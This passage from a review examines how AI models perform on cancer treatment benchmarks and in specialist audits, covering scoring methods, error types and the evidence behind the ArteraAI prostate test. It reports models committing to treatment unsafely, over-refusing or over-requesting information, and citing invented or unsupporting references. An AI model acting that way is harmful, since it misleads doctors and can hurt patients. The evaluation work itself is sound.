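The third answer, a refusal, gets some credit because stopping was right. If the model refuses in ordinary prose instead of filling in the fixed fields, the scorer records a technical failure and excludes the answer from the accuracy figure. On a question where the patient's record already supports treatment, the same refusal counts as a "false stop".

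The list of missing facts gets an F1 score, like the surgery recommendations in the Korean study. Precision is the share of the model's requests that are in the answer key, and recall is the share of the key's facts that the model requested:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model outputs a request for RAS, BRAF, mismatch repair, HER2 (another biomarker), performance status and liver function. Its recall is 1, but its precision is 2/6, so its F1 is 0.5. A request for RAS alone gets 0.67, yet many oncologists would prefer the longer request because the mismatch repair result shows whether immunotherapy is an option. The real scorer also gives less weight to common words such as "status", so the exact numbers would differ.

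### Results for nine models

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 37.2% on the guideline questions. The next five models scored between 30.2% and 32.5%, too close together to rank. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored lowest at 15.8%, well below its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 23.0%.

On 845 of the 2,005 questions (42.1%), none of the nine models was correct. At least one was correct on the other 57.9%, which Zhang, Li and colleagues treat as the highest accuracy a pool of all nine could reach. A hospital could not expect to match that figure, because someone would have to know which of the nine answers to trust.

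Scores varied widely by type of guideline question (three questions of a sixth type are left out):

| What the model has to do | Questions | Best model | No model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal with several permitted treatments | 920 | 49.7% | 21.7% |
| Ask for a missing fact | 348 | 24.1% | 47.4% |
| Ask for evidence to settle which pathway applies | 69 | 44.8% | 34.8% |
| Send the patient to another part of the guideline | 136 | 14.0% | 77.2% |
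| Choose the right pathway at the start | 110 | 19.1% | 64.5% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview made unsafe commitments on 20.6% and 20.9% of the guideline questions, while the other seven models committed too early on 4.2 to 7.7%. Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards models for finishing tasks on their own. Results from the two Gemini versions fit this explanation, because the older one stopped to request evidence 155 times and the newer one only 4 times. But the companies changed many things between versions, and nobody has tested the effect of this kind of training separately.

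"Unsafe" here also means only that the model went ahead when the correct response in the answer key was to stop. No doctor judged whether the patient would have come to harm. A model that picks CAPOX when the guideline allows both CAPOX and FOLFOX could get the same label as one that recommends cetuximab without a gene test.

The seven cautious models, by contrast, acted too rarely. About 16% of the guideline questions call for action, nearly always a switch to a different pathway, but these models acted on only 5 to 9% of all guideline questions. Zhang, Li and colleagues interpret the low scores in the last two rows of the table as a shared inability to work out which pathway applies. Some of the low scores may instead reflect a tendency to ask for more information rather than act.

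Caution didn't lead to high scores on the missing-fact questions either. The seven models answered only 11 to 24% of them correctly. Since they rarely went ahead with treatment, they must usually have asked for something that didn't match the answer key well enough. The scores don't show whether they asked for the wrong fact or too many facts, or used words that the scorer didn't recognise.

### Problems with strict scoring

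When the expected answer is to proceed, the scorer compares the model's words with the guideline's and requires an overlap of at least 0.35. Suppose a patient with breast cancer develops brain metastases, and the expected answer is to go to the guideline's section on the central nervous system. The answer "brain MRI, then stereotactic radiosurgery" shares almost no words with the expected one, although the model may have skipped ahead to a treatment that the section recommends.

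All nine models got a "partial" verdict on 481 of the 845 unsolved questions, so most of these questions were not clear failures. Every model got "incorrect" on only nine guideline questions. Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that the partial answers were poor, because their content scores averaged 0.09 out of 1. But those scores come from the same matching rules as the verdicts, so they can't show whether the rules missed good answers.

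Two oncologists checked the scorer on a sample of 225 questions and agreed with 228 of the 245 verdicts they assessed. This supports the scorer less strongly than it seems to, because the oncologists saw the verdict and the answer key before giving their own opinion, which makes agreement more likely. The paper's contributions list also credits two of its authors with clinical adjudication.

Even a few grading errors can change the 42.1% figure a lot, because a question stops being unsolved if just one of its nine partial answers should have been graded correct. One oncologist would have upgraded 2.7% of the partial verdicts to correct, and the other 9%. If these errors were independent, 22% of the 481 questions would stop being unsolved at the lower rate (1 − 0.973⁹) and 57% at the higher one (1 − 0.91⁹). Errors on the same question probably occur together, so the real effect is likely smaller.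 The oncologists would also have downgraded 5 to 15% of the correct verdicts, but this matters mainly for the 235 questions that only one model solved. Overall, 42.1% is probably too high, though it is hard to say by how much.

In a separate audit, two other oncologists reviewed the key's answers to 80 of the 845 unsolved questions without seeing the models' answers. At least one of them judged the key wrong on 3 questions, and both did on 2 of those. Both could trace 76 of the key's answers to the right place in the source. Outright mistakes in the guideline key therefore seem rare.

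However, the auditors judged whether the answer in the key was right, and another answer could also be right. They rated the key "correct or arguable" on all nine questions that every model got wrong, but the paper describes six of them as having an "ambiguous routing target". The audit also included only three case-report questions, although case reports make up a third of the unsolved set.

The case reports are the weakest part of the benchmark. Doctors tend to publish unusual cases, so the answer key often contains a treatment that most oncologists would not choose first. Zhang, Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a wrong answer means only that the model did not reproduce the treating doctor's decision. The scoring is also strict. If the patient received FOLFOX with bevacizumab and the model suggests FOLFIRI with bevacizumab, the F1 score is 0.5 and the answer is marked partially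 correct, although doctors often consider either one a reasonable first treatment. Of the case-report questions, 66.3% went unsolved by all nine models, compared with 35.7% of the guideline questions. The 35.7% figure better reflects how often all nine models failed to follow the guidelines.

### Why expert graders give higher marks

A benchmark with much more detailed scoring also gave some models high marks, as the Split oncologists had. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, tested 30 models on the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal cancer, which starts behind the nose. They broke good answers down into 17,688 separate criteria and used a language model to check the models' answers against them. For treatment decisions, the models scored between 32 and 94 out of 100, with GPT-5.1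 scoring highest.

Their breakdown of mistakes helps explain the gap. Across all 30 models, answers contradicted 3.2% of the criteria for treatment decisions and left out 19.3%. The typical treatment plan was therefore incomplete rather than wrong. A grader may still give such a plan a high mark, but a strict scorer often won't. In one case in *When Cases Get Rare* (2026), the expected answer was to readmit the patient, start the immunotherapy drug pembrolizumab and repeat the brain scan. The model named only pembrolizumab, which did not count as equivalent. *OpenTumorBoard* (2026) scores details more leniently, giving 4 points when the main decision is right and only something like the dose or sequence differs.

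The tasks also differ. In Split, the models received the documents prepared for a board meeting and wrote a full plan, while most ODBB questions leave out something the model has to ask for. Scores also depend on how the questions are worded. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues replaced their focused questions with broad ones, the kind a busy doctor may well type, decision scores fell for all 30 models, typically by about 10 points.

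High averages can also hide dangerous mistakes. In the treatment part of the nasopharyngeal benchmark, one model, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 95.1 out of 100 for safety but failed at least one safety criterion in 26.6% of cases. Each case has four or five safety criteria on average, so a 5% failure rate on each is enough to cause at least one failure in about one case in five.

A strict score of 37% and a high grade from the oncologists in Split can therefore both be accurate, but neither estimates how often a patient would get the wrong treatment.

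Using a language model as the judge is a compromise between word matching and human grading. It can recognise a good answer in unfamiliar words, and it is much cheaper than specialists, who would each have needed about 67 hours to check all of ODBB. Unlike a fixed program, however, it can give different marks on different runs and may favour answers from models like itself. In the nasopharyngeal study, the judge gave the same verdict as an expert on 80.1% of criteria, compared with 84.0% between two experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median agreement of 83% across 13 studies. The figure depends heavily on how agreement is defined. In one of these studies, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

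### Excessive refusal and wrongful approval

A model that always asks for more tests would rarely commit to an unsafe treatment, but it would be of little use. In *OpenMTB-Audit*, Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models reject treatments that they should send to an oncologist for review. They created 500 synthetic lung cancer cases, each with a proposed drug, and asked models to label the proposal "supported", "partially supported", "unsupported" or "insufficient information". In 60 cases the right label was "partially supported", because the drug suited the tumour's mutation but the patient was very frail or had already had many treatments.

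The researchers tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in eight set-ups and report "over-refusal" of 83.3 to 100%. This figure counts every label other than "partially supported", so it includes approvals as well as refusals. When GPT-4o worked through a checklist, it refused 29 of the 60 proposals as "unsupported" and approved the other 31 as "supported", without the necessary warning. Approving a proposal without that warning is probably the more dangerous mistake.

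Another 60 cases lacked a critical fact, such as the stage or performance status. GPT-4o committed prematurely by approving the drug outright in 24 of these cases with a plain prompt and in 13 with the checklist.

Ashrafi and colleagues also built a program with fixed rules, which labelled 91.2% of all cases correctly, including 56 of the 60 "partially supported" ones. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the same team designed both the rules and the labels from the same evidence. When they removed five types of mutation from the program's knowledge base, its accuracy on the affected cases fell to 47.9%, mainly because it requested more information.

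Two oncologists labelled 50 of the cases, most of which were chosen because AI systems had disagreed about them. One matched the benchmark on all 50 and the other on 34. Of the ten cases labelled "insufficient information", the second oncologist agreed on only one, and often considered the mutation result enough to go ahead. Whether a commitment is premature therefore depends partly on which facts a doctor considers essential. ODBB has the same problem because it penalises models for not asking for the facts in its key.

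### Tests for agents, and the age of the models

ODBB gave models one question at a time and no tools. *MTBBench* (2025) tests agents that choose which files to open, as a molecular tumour board might. It has 573 multiple-choice or true/false questions about 66 patients, mostly on tissue slides, blood tests, survival and recurrence, so it barely tests treatment choice. Models that opened more files tended to be more accurate. The best model correctly answered 69.1% of the questions in the part with images and blood tests, but predictions of survival and recurrence in that part were mostly close to chance. Tools such as image models and a literature search improved results on some tasks by up to 11.2%. The benchmark has no cases where the agent should point out that the information is incomplete, so it can't test for premature commitment.

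These tests used models of very different ages. MTBBench used models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and o4-mini. OpenMTB-Audit ran in June and July 2026 but used 2024 versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so its results may not apply to current models. Eight of ODBB's nine models came out between December 2025 and April 2026, and the ninth is older.

The few results for GPT-5.6, a later release, come from other benchmarks. GPT-5.6-Sol ranked first of eight models in *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), which used difficult diagnostic cases from general medicine. GPT-5.6-Luna scored slightly lower than the older GPT-5.1 for decision quality in the nasopharyngeal study (82.1 against 85.1 in the larger of two patient groups). This lower score, like the drop from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is a reason for hospitals to test a new version before replacing the old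 one.

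## Errors that specialists found in treatment suggestions

Match rates and benchmark scores show how often answers were wrong, but doctors also need to know what the errors were. Suggesting a drug that has left the market is a different problem from omitting a blood test. A specialist has to read the answers closely to find such errors.

One oncologist did this for Almeida, Borges and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations*, a test of AI agents on 72 patients from a private clinic in Curitiba, Brazil. The oncologist checked every claim in ten treatment plans, which took 15 hours and 45 minutes. The plans came from one of the study's best systems. Agents running on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash searched the web and the medical literature, and a separate fact-checking agent reviewed the draft. The plans still contained 75 errors:

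| Error | Number |
|---|---|
| Right recommendation, wrong reason | 17 |
| Wrong or imprecise recommendation | 15 |
| Real reference that does not support the claim | 12 |
| Missing recommendation | 12 |
| Overconfident statement | 8 |
| Right recommendation, incomplete reason | 5 |
| Outdated claim | 4 |
| Invented reference | 2 |

An oncologist working alone found 75 errors, or seven or eight per plan. In 27 of them, the plan gave wrong or imprecise advice or left something out. The other 48 concerned the reasons, the references or the degree of certainty. The oncologist did not grade the errors by harm, so the count does not show how many patients the plans would have hurt.

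### Invented and misread case facts

Specialists found few hallucinations, the errors that get most of the attention. In *When AI joins the table*, Dehdab, Afat and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-4o the referral letters of 138 patients with soft tissue sarcoma, a rare cancer of muscle, fat and similar tissues. Two sarcoma specialists at the hospital in Tübingen, Germany, compared ChatGPT-4o's answers with the tumour board's decisions and found four false statements in the answers.

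In the most serious error, ChatGPT-4o recommended postoperative radiotherapy as if surgeons had already removed the tumour, although the case involved neoadjuvant treatment, which is given before surgery. A patient treated on this advice could get radiation at the wrong time, or a second course on the same tissue if the earlier treatment had included it. In another answer, the model reported a translocation (a swapped piece of chromosome) when the letter described extra copies of the MDM2 gene. Pathologists use these two findings to tell types of sarcoma apart, so the mistake could lead to treatment for the wrong disease. The other two errors were recommending a PET-CT scan that the German guideline does not support and misreading blood tests that doctors had ordered because of an earlier rectal cancer.

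The researchers entered all the cases one after another in a single chat, so details of one patient may have slipped into the answer for another. A hospital can reduce this risk by starting a new chat for each patient.

*Analysis of Large Language Model Decision Making* (Buonaiuto, Caltavituro and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on the cases of 844 Italian patients with early breast cancer. It found hallucinations in 3% of GPT-4o's case summaries, or about 25 patients, and none in the treatment decisions that followed.

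### Outdated drugs and drugs given too early

Multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, is a hard test of whether a model is up to date because new drugs arrive quickly. Patients usually relapse and move on to another treatment, and doctors call each treatment a line of therapy. Regulators often approve a new drug only for patients who have already had a certain number of lines.

Zhai, Bar and colleagues (2025), in *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology*, put 50 myeloma scenarios to five systems. Three were general-purpose models. Myelo, a chatbot from the International Myeloma Foundation, uses retrieval. HopeAI is a commercial agent that collects and pools results from clinical trials. Three blood cancer specialists rated every answer without knowing which system had produced it. The figures are shares of the 150 ratings each system received:

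| System | Mostly or completely accurate | Mostly or completely relevant and current | Hallucination | Usable without editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopeAI | 82.0% | 85.3% | 5.3% | 25.3% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 64.7% | 57.3% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Myelo | 58.7% | 56.0% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.0% | 51.3% | 10.0% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48.0% | 46.0% | 8.0% | 4.0% |

The specialists also rated 74% of HopeAI's answers mostly or completely comprehensive, compared with 36% for o1-preview and about 30% for the other three.

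Two of the paper's eight authors, including the corresponding author, work for HopeAI and own shares in it. The raters had no financial ties to the company and outside statisticians analysed the results, which makes biased scoring less likely. But the team still chose the disease, the type of question and the competing systems, and a tool built to summarise trials should do well on questions about new drugs.

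Even HopeAI's 25.3% overstates how much of its advice a clinic could use unchanged. The figure represents 38 "usable" ratings out of 150. The specialists disagreed about 32 of the 50 answers, and each of those must have received at least one "usable" rating. That leaves at most six "usable" ratings for answers on which all three specialists agreed, so at most two answers could have been rated usable by all three.

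The raters' comments describe several kinds of outdated or premature advice:

- Four of the five systems recommended belantamab mafodotin in at least one scenario, although its maker had withdrawn it from the market. Two also suggested melflufen, another withdrawn drug.
- Three systems suggested the CAR-T treatment ide-cel after one earlier line of therapy, when US approval required at least two. In CAR-T, a laboratory alters the patient's own immune cells so that they attack the cancer.
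- Three systems, HopeAI among them, recommended teclistamab or elranatamab for patients who had had two or three earlier lines. Both drugs, which link immune cells to cancer cells, had approval only after four.
- All the systems often left out talquetamab, a newer drug, where it would have been suitable.

Zhai and colleagues don't report how often each mistake occurred across the 50 scenarios. Some mistakes are likely to do more harm than others. Suggesting a withdrawn drug would probably delay treatment, because a pharmacy cannot easily supply it. CAR-T can cause severe immune reactions, and a patient who receives it too early takes that risk without the evidence that supported its approval. The raters also objected to a four-drug combination because its US approval was still pending. Doctors can prescribe drugs outside their approval when the trial results are good, so suggesting the combination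 may not have been a clinical mistake.

Zhai and colleagues report that all the answers came from June 2024, but OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. At least some answers must be later than stated, which makes it harder to judge what counted as outdated. All five systems are now at least two years old, and newer models may have information about these drugs but not about more recent ones. Searching the web does not fully prevent outdated claims, which made up four of the 75 errors in the Brazilian plans.

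### Surgery and drugs in the wrong order

A plan can include all the right treatments but in the wrong order. For a large, aggressive sarcoma, doctors often give chemotherapy or radiotherapy before the operation, partly to make the tumour easier to remove. If surgery comes first, the patient loses that benefit and may need a bigger operation, or surgeons may leave some of the cancer behind.

The Tübingen specialists judged ChatGPT-4o's order of treatment wrong in 32 of 138 cases (23%) and its choice of chemotherapy wrong in 18 of the 64 cases where they assessed it (28%). These errors were far more common than hallucinations. The specialists compared the suggestions with their own board's decisions, so some of the errors may be defensible alternatives, although they accepted a different order of treatment if it was reasonable.

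In myeloma, the order of treatments matters because several drugs attack the same molecule on the cancer cells. If the disease returns after one of these drugs, the cells may have lost that molecule, and another drug aimed at it may not work. Only HopeAI's answer accounted for this in one scenario. In another scenario, none of the five systems' answers included the option of switching to a different target. In a third, the answers from o1-preview and Gemini left out bridging therapy, which controls the disease during the weeks it takes to prepare CAR-T cells.

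### Misjudged operability in pancreatic cancer

Surgery offers the main chance of a cure for pancreatic cancer, but the tumour often grows around major blood vessels. If it only touches them, chemotherapy may shrink it enough for an operation. Doctors must therefore decide which patients can have surgery now, which should have chemotherapy first, and which need palliative treatment, which aims to prolong life and relieve symptoms.

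In *AI-assisted tumor board decision-making in pancreatic oncology*, Mergen, Busch and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B, a model that hospitals can run themselves. They gave it the records of 42 patients in Munich and asked it to choose a treatment option for each. With the two best prompts, the model matched the tumour board in 33 cases (79%). But for the seven patients for whom the board had recommended chemotherapy first, it suggested immediate surgery for two and palliative treatment for five.

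One of the two patients had a tumour about 3 cm across that had closed off a major vein junction and touched more than half the circumference of an important artery. Llama recommended immediate surgery because the tumour was small and had not spread. A surgeon following this advice might open the abdomen and find that they could not remove the whole tumour.

Suggesting too little treatment could be a worse mistake. One patient had a tumour touching several vessels, with unclear spots in the spleen and a lung nodule. The model interpreted these as possible spread and recommended palliative treatment, while the board recommended chemotherapy with the aim of operating afterwards. Under the model's recommendation, the patient would have lost a chance of a cure.

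Seven patients are too few to give a precise failure rate. The model might find up to 41% of such patients in a larger group, according to the study's confidence interval. The three-answer format also made the model look worse in one case, where it sensibly suggested confirming the diagnosis before chemotherapy but the scoring did not allow for that answer.

### Other illnesses and earlier treatment

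The specialists in Tübingen found that ChatGPT-4o had ignored the patient's other illnesses or earlier treatment in 4 of 138 cases (3%) and had considered them only partly in another 16 (12%). One example of a complete failure, from their scoring guide, is recommending more doxorubicin for someone who has already had the maximum lifetime dose. Too much doxorubicin can permanently damage the heart.

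This was the model's best result, but it came from a prompt with instructions to extract earlier treatments, other illnesses and total doses before answering. A doctor who types a short question may get a worse answer.

The model also cannot account for illnesses left out of its input. GPT-4o recommended a gene test for all 844 patients, and Buonaiuto and colleagues suggest that one reason was that they had given it no information about other illnesses. The test helps doctors decide whether chemotherapy is worthwhile, so it is of little use for someone too frail to have chemotherapy.

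### False references and unjustified certainty

A correct suggestion can still cite a faulty reference. In the Italian study, GPT-4o gave at least one faulty reference in 25 to 28% of cases, depending on the stage of the decision. Most of the faulty references were on the right topic but did not fit the patient's situation. Similarly, in the Brazilian count, 12 references were real but did not support the claim, and only 2 were invented.

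An older system produced far more fabricated citations. Berman (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Therapy Suggestion for Molecular Tumor Boards*, connected Llama-2-7b, a small model from 2023, to PubMed, a database of medical papers. The model was supposed to base its answers on the papers it retrieved, but 17% of the articles it cited did not exist and another 3% were not in PubMed, which suggests that it also drew on its training. Software can check whether a cited paper exists, but it is harder to check whether the paper supports the advice for a particular patient.

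Some of the eight overconfident statements in the Brazilian plans presented uncertain research as settled. The others depended on a fact missing from the case summary. These can lead to premature commitment, which the benchmarks measured. The harm depends on how the doctor responds, because a confident answer may discourage them from ordering a test that would have changed the treatment.

### Whether search, fact-checking and extra agents help

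Almeida and colleagues compared seven ways of using a model on the same 72 patients, 18 for each stage of breast cancer. In the simplest, a model answered alone. In three others, it could search the web, read PubMed abstracts, or read abstracts and full papers. The remaining three used several agents. In the first of these, a main agent combined the work of four subagents, for drugs, surgery, radiotherapy and tests. The second added a fact-checker to this setup. The third also had a fact-checker, but the main agent created its own subagents.

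Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 1,147 scoring criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. It had access to the decisions of the patients' doctors, but the systems being tested did not. A plan's score was its total points divided by the maximum it could earn. Suppose a case gives 10 points for the right drug, 6 for a heart scan and −8 for an unsuitable extra drug. A plan with both drugs and no scan scores (10 − 8) / 16, or 0.125. The highest score in the study, 0.594, therefore does not mean that 59.4% of patients would have received the right treatment.

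The paper gives scores for each part of treatment, and adding them up gives these totals, accurate to within about 0.002:

| Set-up | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.405 | 0.492 | 0.524 | 0.527 | 0.545 |
| Web search | 0.393 | 0.495 | 0.570 | 0.569 | – |
| PubMed abstracts | 0.362 | 0.501 | 0.548 | 0.564 | – |
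| Abstracts and full papers | 0.399 | 0.504 | 0.545 | – | – |
| Four subagents | 0.469 | 0.465 | 0.519 | – | – |
| Four subagents and fact-checker | 0.405 | 0.486 | 0.584 | – | – |
| Own subagents and fact-checker | 0.431 | 0.513 | 0.581 | 0.577 | 0.594 |

For the three models on the right, the most complex setup scored about 0.05 higher than the model alone. Web search alone gave Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 most of that gain. Adding a fact-checker to the four subagents raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's score by 0.065 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 0.064. Almeida and colleagues suggest that weaker models benefit less from tools. The results for web search fit this, but the four subagents without a fact-checker helped the weakest model and neither of the other two.

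Most of the improvement came from recommending tests, which accounted for 0.043 of GPT-5.5's gain of 0.050 and 0.039 of Gemini 3.5 Flash's gain of 0.057. Scores for surgery and radiotherapy hardly changed. Agents may therefore be better at completing a checklist than at making difficult treatment choices. Average scores were lowest in stage III (0.441, compared with 0.545 in stage I), where doctors have to combine more treatments and choose their order.

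These differences are small, and the top score has a standard deviation of 0.025, so the best systems are too close to rank. One of the tested models generated the scoring criteria, which rest on decisions at a single clinic. A language model also did the grading, and nobody compared the criteria with ones written by oncologists.

All eight types of error remained after the fact-checker's review. The fact-checker could search for evidence but had no access to the other agents' findings or reasoning. The oncologist read plans from only one set-up, so nobody knows how many errors the fact-checker had already removed.

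In the myeloma study, retrieval and agents did not lower the hallucination rate. Myelo and HopeAI both had a rate of 5.3%, compared with 3.3% for o1-preview. HopeAI's answers were more accurate overall, but the systems probably used different underlying models, so the study cannot show whether the agent design was the reason.

### Answers that change with the wording or the patient

Unstable answers have been a concern since at least 2023, when *Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots for Cancer Treatment Information* tested ChatGPT on 26 cancer diagnoses, using four wordings for each. Only 9 diagnoses received the same scores for all four wordings. All 102 answers that recommended a treatment included at least one from the NCCN guideline, but 35 of them (34.3%) also included one that did not follow it. That rate comes from a much older model and should not be applied to current ones.

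Prompt wording also affected newer models. When Mergen and colleagues added example cases to the prompt, Llama correctly identified all three remaining test patients who should have had chemotherapy first. But it also suggested chemotherapy first for 12 other patients, 6 of whom should have had surgery and 6 palliative treatment. For the 30 patients tested with every prompt, accuracy ranged from 57% to 87%.

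In Berman's study, the results also changed when a clinician asked their own questions. The share of answers that agreed with the molecular tumour board fell from 32% to 25%, but the share that gave a plausible alternative rose from 16% to 38%. The test was small, and the model could give different answers to the same question, which a doctor who asks only once would not see.

Advice might also change with a patient's race, income or sex. To test this, researchers would have to change only that detail and compare the answers, which none of the studies in this section did. Berman's automatic questions contained only the cancer type and the mutation, which prevents this kind of bias but also means the answers can't take the patient's needs into account.

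Testing for bias by changing a patient detail, such as income, takes many repeated runs. In the Korean tumour board study, GPT-4o's answers to identical cases varied so much that if researchers changed the patient's income in 100 cases and ran each version once, about 32 pairs of answers would differ even if income had no effect. Some differences would also be medically correct. Doctors interpret the breast cancer gene test differently before and after menopause, for example, so a change in advice for that reason is not bias.

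### Which errors a busy specialist would notice

Specialists are most likely to notice advice that conflicts with something they already know. An oncologist who has met the sarcoma patient knows that the operation has not happened yet. A myeloma specialist probably knows how many earlier treatments a patient must have had before CAR-T. A general oncologist who treats myeloma a few times a year may not, and these doctors have more to gain from the software.

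Omissions are harder to notice because a plan that leaves out talquetamab can still list several reasonable drugs. Faulty references are also easy to miss when the cited paper exists and has a suitable title, since the doctor would have to open it to find the problem. The oncologist in the Brazilian study took about 95 minutes to check everything in each plan, far longer than a tumour board can spend on one patient. Experiments are needed to measure how many errors doctors catch in practice.

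A wrong reason for the right treatment may do no harm at first. It becomes a problem if side effects force a change of plan and the doctor relies on the same reason to choose the next drug.

The palliative recommendations in Munich are perhaps the serious errors that a doctor would most easily accept, because the tumours did surround or touch major vessels and advising against surgery sounds cautious. If the doctor agreed, the patient would never find out whether chemotherapy could have made an operation possible, and the advice would seem right when the cancer progressed.

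## Prediction models trained on the records of past patients

A specialist can find mistakes in a treatment plan by reading it, but a prediction model usually outputs only a number, such as a 40% chance that the cancer will return. Even an accurate number can lead doctors to treat the wrong patients.

### Risk and benefit

Suppose a drug cuts recurrence from 40% to 36% in a high-risk group and from 20% to 10% in a lower-risk group. A hospital has 100 patients in each group but only enough of the drug to treat 100 patients in total. If it uses an accurate prognostic model to choose the patients most likely to relapse, it will prevent 4 recurrences, whereas treating the lower-risk group would prevent 10.

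To choose well, the hospital needs the individual treatment effect, which is the expected difference in outcome with and without treatment for patients with given features:

τ(x) = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | X = x]

Here x stands for the features, Y₁ for the outcome with the drug and Y₀ for the outcome without it, where 1 means a recurrence and 0 means none. The effect is 0.36 − 0.40 = −0.04 in the high-risk group and 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10 in the other group. Despite its name, the effect is an average over everyone who shares the same features.

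Risk is a good guide to benefit if the treatment lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion. In Urology Times' *Setting the stage*, the radiation oncologist Amar Kishan gives the example of a treatment that halves the risk of metastasis (spread to distant organs). It lowers the risk by 10 percentage points for a patient who starts at 20%, but by only 1 point for a patient who starts at 2%. Doctors often rely on this assumption when they give stronger treatment to patients with a worse prognosis. The assumption fails in the invented example because the drug works less well on the high-risk tumours, and a prognostic model can't detect that.

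### Confounding by indication

Estimates of treatment effects from hospital records are confounded in the same way as the survival comparison in the Korean liver cancer registry. When the confounding comes from doctors' reasons for choosing a treatment, statisticians call it confounding by indication.

Doctors tend to add hormone therapy to radiotherapy when a prostate cancer looks aggressive. Suppose 12% of the men who had hormone therapy later develop metastases, compared with 6% of those who had radiotherapy alone. A model trained on these records could predict that hormone therapy raises the risk of metastasis, even if the treated men would have had a 24% risk without it.

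Adjusting for recorded facts such as tumour grade removes only part of this bias, and the rest can create false differences between groups. If doctors give hormone therapy to most younger men but, among older men, only to those with the worst tumours, the therapy will seem to work less well in older men.

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so the two arms are alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded. This also holds within any subgroup defined by information from before treatment. Researchers can therefore run a new model on stored biopsy slides from an old trial, split the patients by the model's score and compare outcomes between the arms within each group.

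They then need an interaction test, which checks whether the treatment effect differs between the groups. Finding a significant effect in one group and no significant effect in the other is not enough, because the second group may be too small to show one. If a model splits a trial into equal halves whose treatment effects differ by as much as the overall effect, detecting that difference takes about four times as many patients as detecting the overall effect.

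### The ArteraAI prostate test

The ArteraAI test is one of the few AI tools with this kind of evidence. It is meant to help with a common decision in prostate cancer: whether to add several months of hormone therapy to radiotherapy. Hormone therapy blocks the male hormones that help the tumour grow, but it can cause hot flushes, muscle loss and osteoporosis. Most men who have radiotherapy alone never develop metastases.

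In *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*, Spratt, Tang and colleagues (2023) describe how they built the hormone part of the test. They first cut biopsy slides from four trials into more than 2.5 million small image patches. A neural network learned to recognise tissue patterns from these patches, without any data on patients' outcomes. The researchers then trained a second model on the image features and clinical data of 2,024 men to score how much hormone therapy would reduce a man's risk of metastasis. Roughly the top third of scores count as "positive".

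The model was trained on 2,024 men from two trials. Every man in one trial had hormone therapy, and nobody in the other did. Both trials were randomised, but the first compared durations of hormone therapy and the second compared doses of radiation. The model's estimate of the effect of hormone therapy could therefore reflect other differences between the trials.

The claim depends on a fifth trial, RTOG 9408, which assigned men at random to radiotherapy with or without four months of hormones. The researchers fixed the model before testing it on the 1,594 men with usable slides:

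| Group | Men | Metastasis by 15 years, radiotherapy alone | With hormones | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,594 | 9.8% | 5.9% | 0.64 |
| Positive | 543 | 14.4% | 4.0% | 0.34 |
| Negative | 1,051 | 7.4% | 6.9% | 0.92 |

The interaction was significant (p = 0.01). Doctors would have to treat about 10 positive men, or about 200 negative men, to prevent one metastasis within 15 years.

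Men who tested positive also had a higher risk without hormone therapy, so even a purely prognostic score would have shown some difference in benefit. If the therapy had worked equally well in both groups, with the overall hazard ratio of 0.64, positive men would have gained about 5 percentage points and negative men about 3. The actual gains were 10.5 and 0.5, so the score seems to contain information about how well hormone therapy works.

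But hormones may still help a man who tests negative. The confidence interval for negative men runs from 3.7 percentage points fewer metastases with hormones to 2.8 points more. The interaction between test result and treatment was not significant for overall survival (p = 0.23). Spratt and colleagues point out that 78% of deaths in the trial were not from prostate cancer, which makes such a difference hard to detect. That is a fair explanation, but it leaves open whether choosing treatment by the test would help men live longer.

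The paper describes the two statisticians who ran the validation as independent, but it lists both as affiliated with Artera, the company that makes the test. This matters less because the researchers had finalized the model before the validation. Another 380 men in the trial had no usable slides, but they were spread almost evenly between the arms, so the comparison should still be fair.

### What the FDA authorised

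In 2025 the FDA authorised ArteraAI Prostate for prognosis only (Shryock, 2025, *FDA grants De Novo authorization for first AI-powered prostate cancer prognostic tool*). According to the FDA's review, the software estimates the 10-year risk of metastasis and of death from prostate cancer in men aged 55 or over whose cancer has not spread. It calculates these risks from slides alone. A laboratory can enter clinical data, but these appear only in the printed report.

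In the main study of 886 men, 28.1% of the high-risk group developed metastases within 10 years, compared with 3.3% of the low-risk group and 8.1% overall. These figures support the forecast of risk but do not show whether hormone therapy would lower it.

A sample report for Artera's commercial test includes a hormone therapy result and says that a man with a negative result will "likely not benefit" from the therapy. That claim comes from the analysis of RTOG 9408 and is outside the FDA authorisation, but a doctor who has heard that the test is "FDA authorised" could easily assume that the authorisation covers it. Artera's claims for its breast cancer test also go beyond the FDA's description. The FDA describes the test's outputs as a risk score and risks of metastasis, while Artera's website says that the test predicts which patients aged 50 or older with no cancer in their lymph nodes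 will benefit from chemotherapy.

Artera has also changed how it describes the test's place in the NCCN guidelines. An earlier brochure called the test the only recommended predictive tool for short-term hormone therapy, but the company's website now describes the listing as prognostic.

### When risk and predicted benefit conflict

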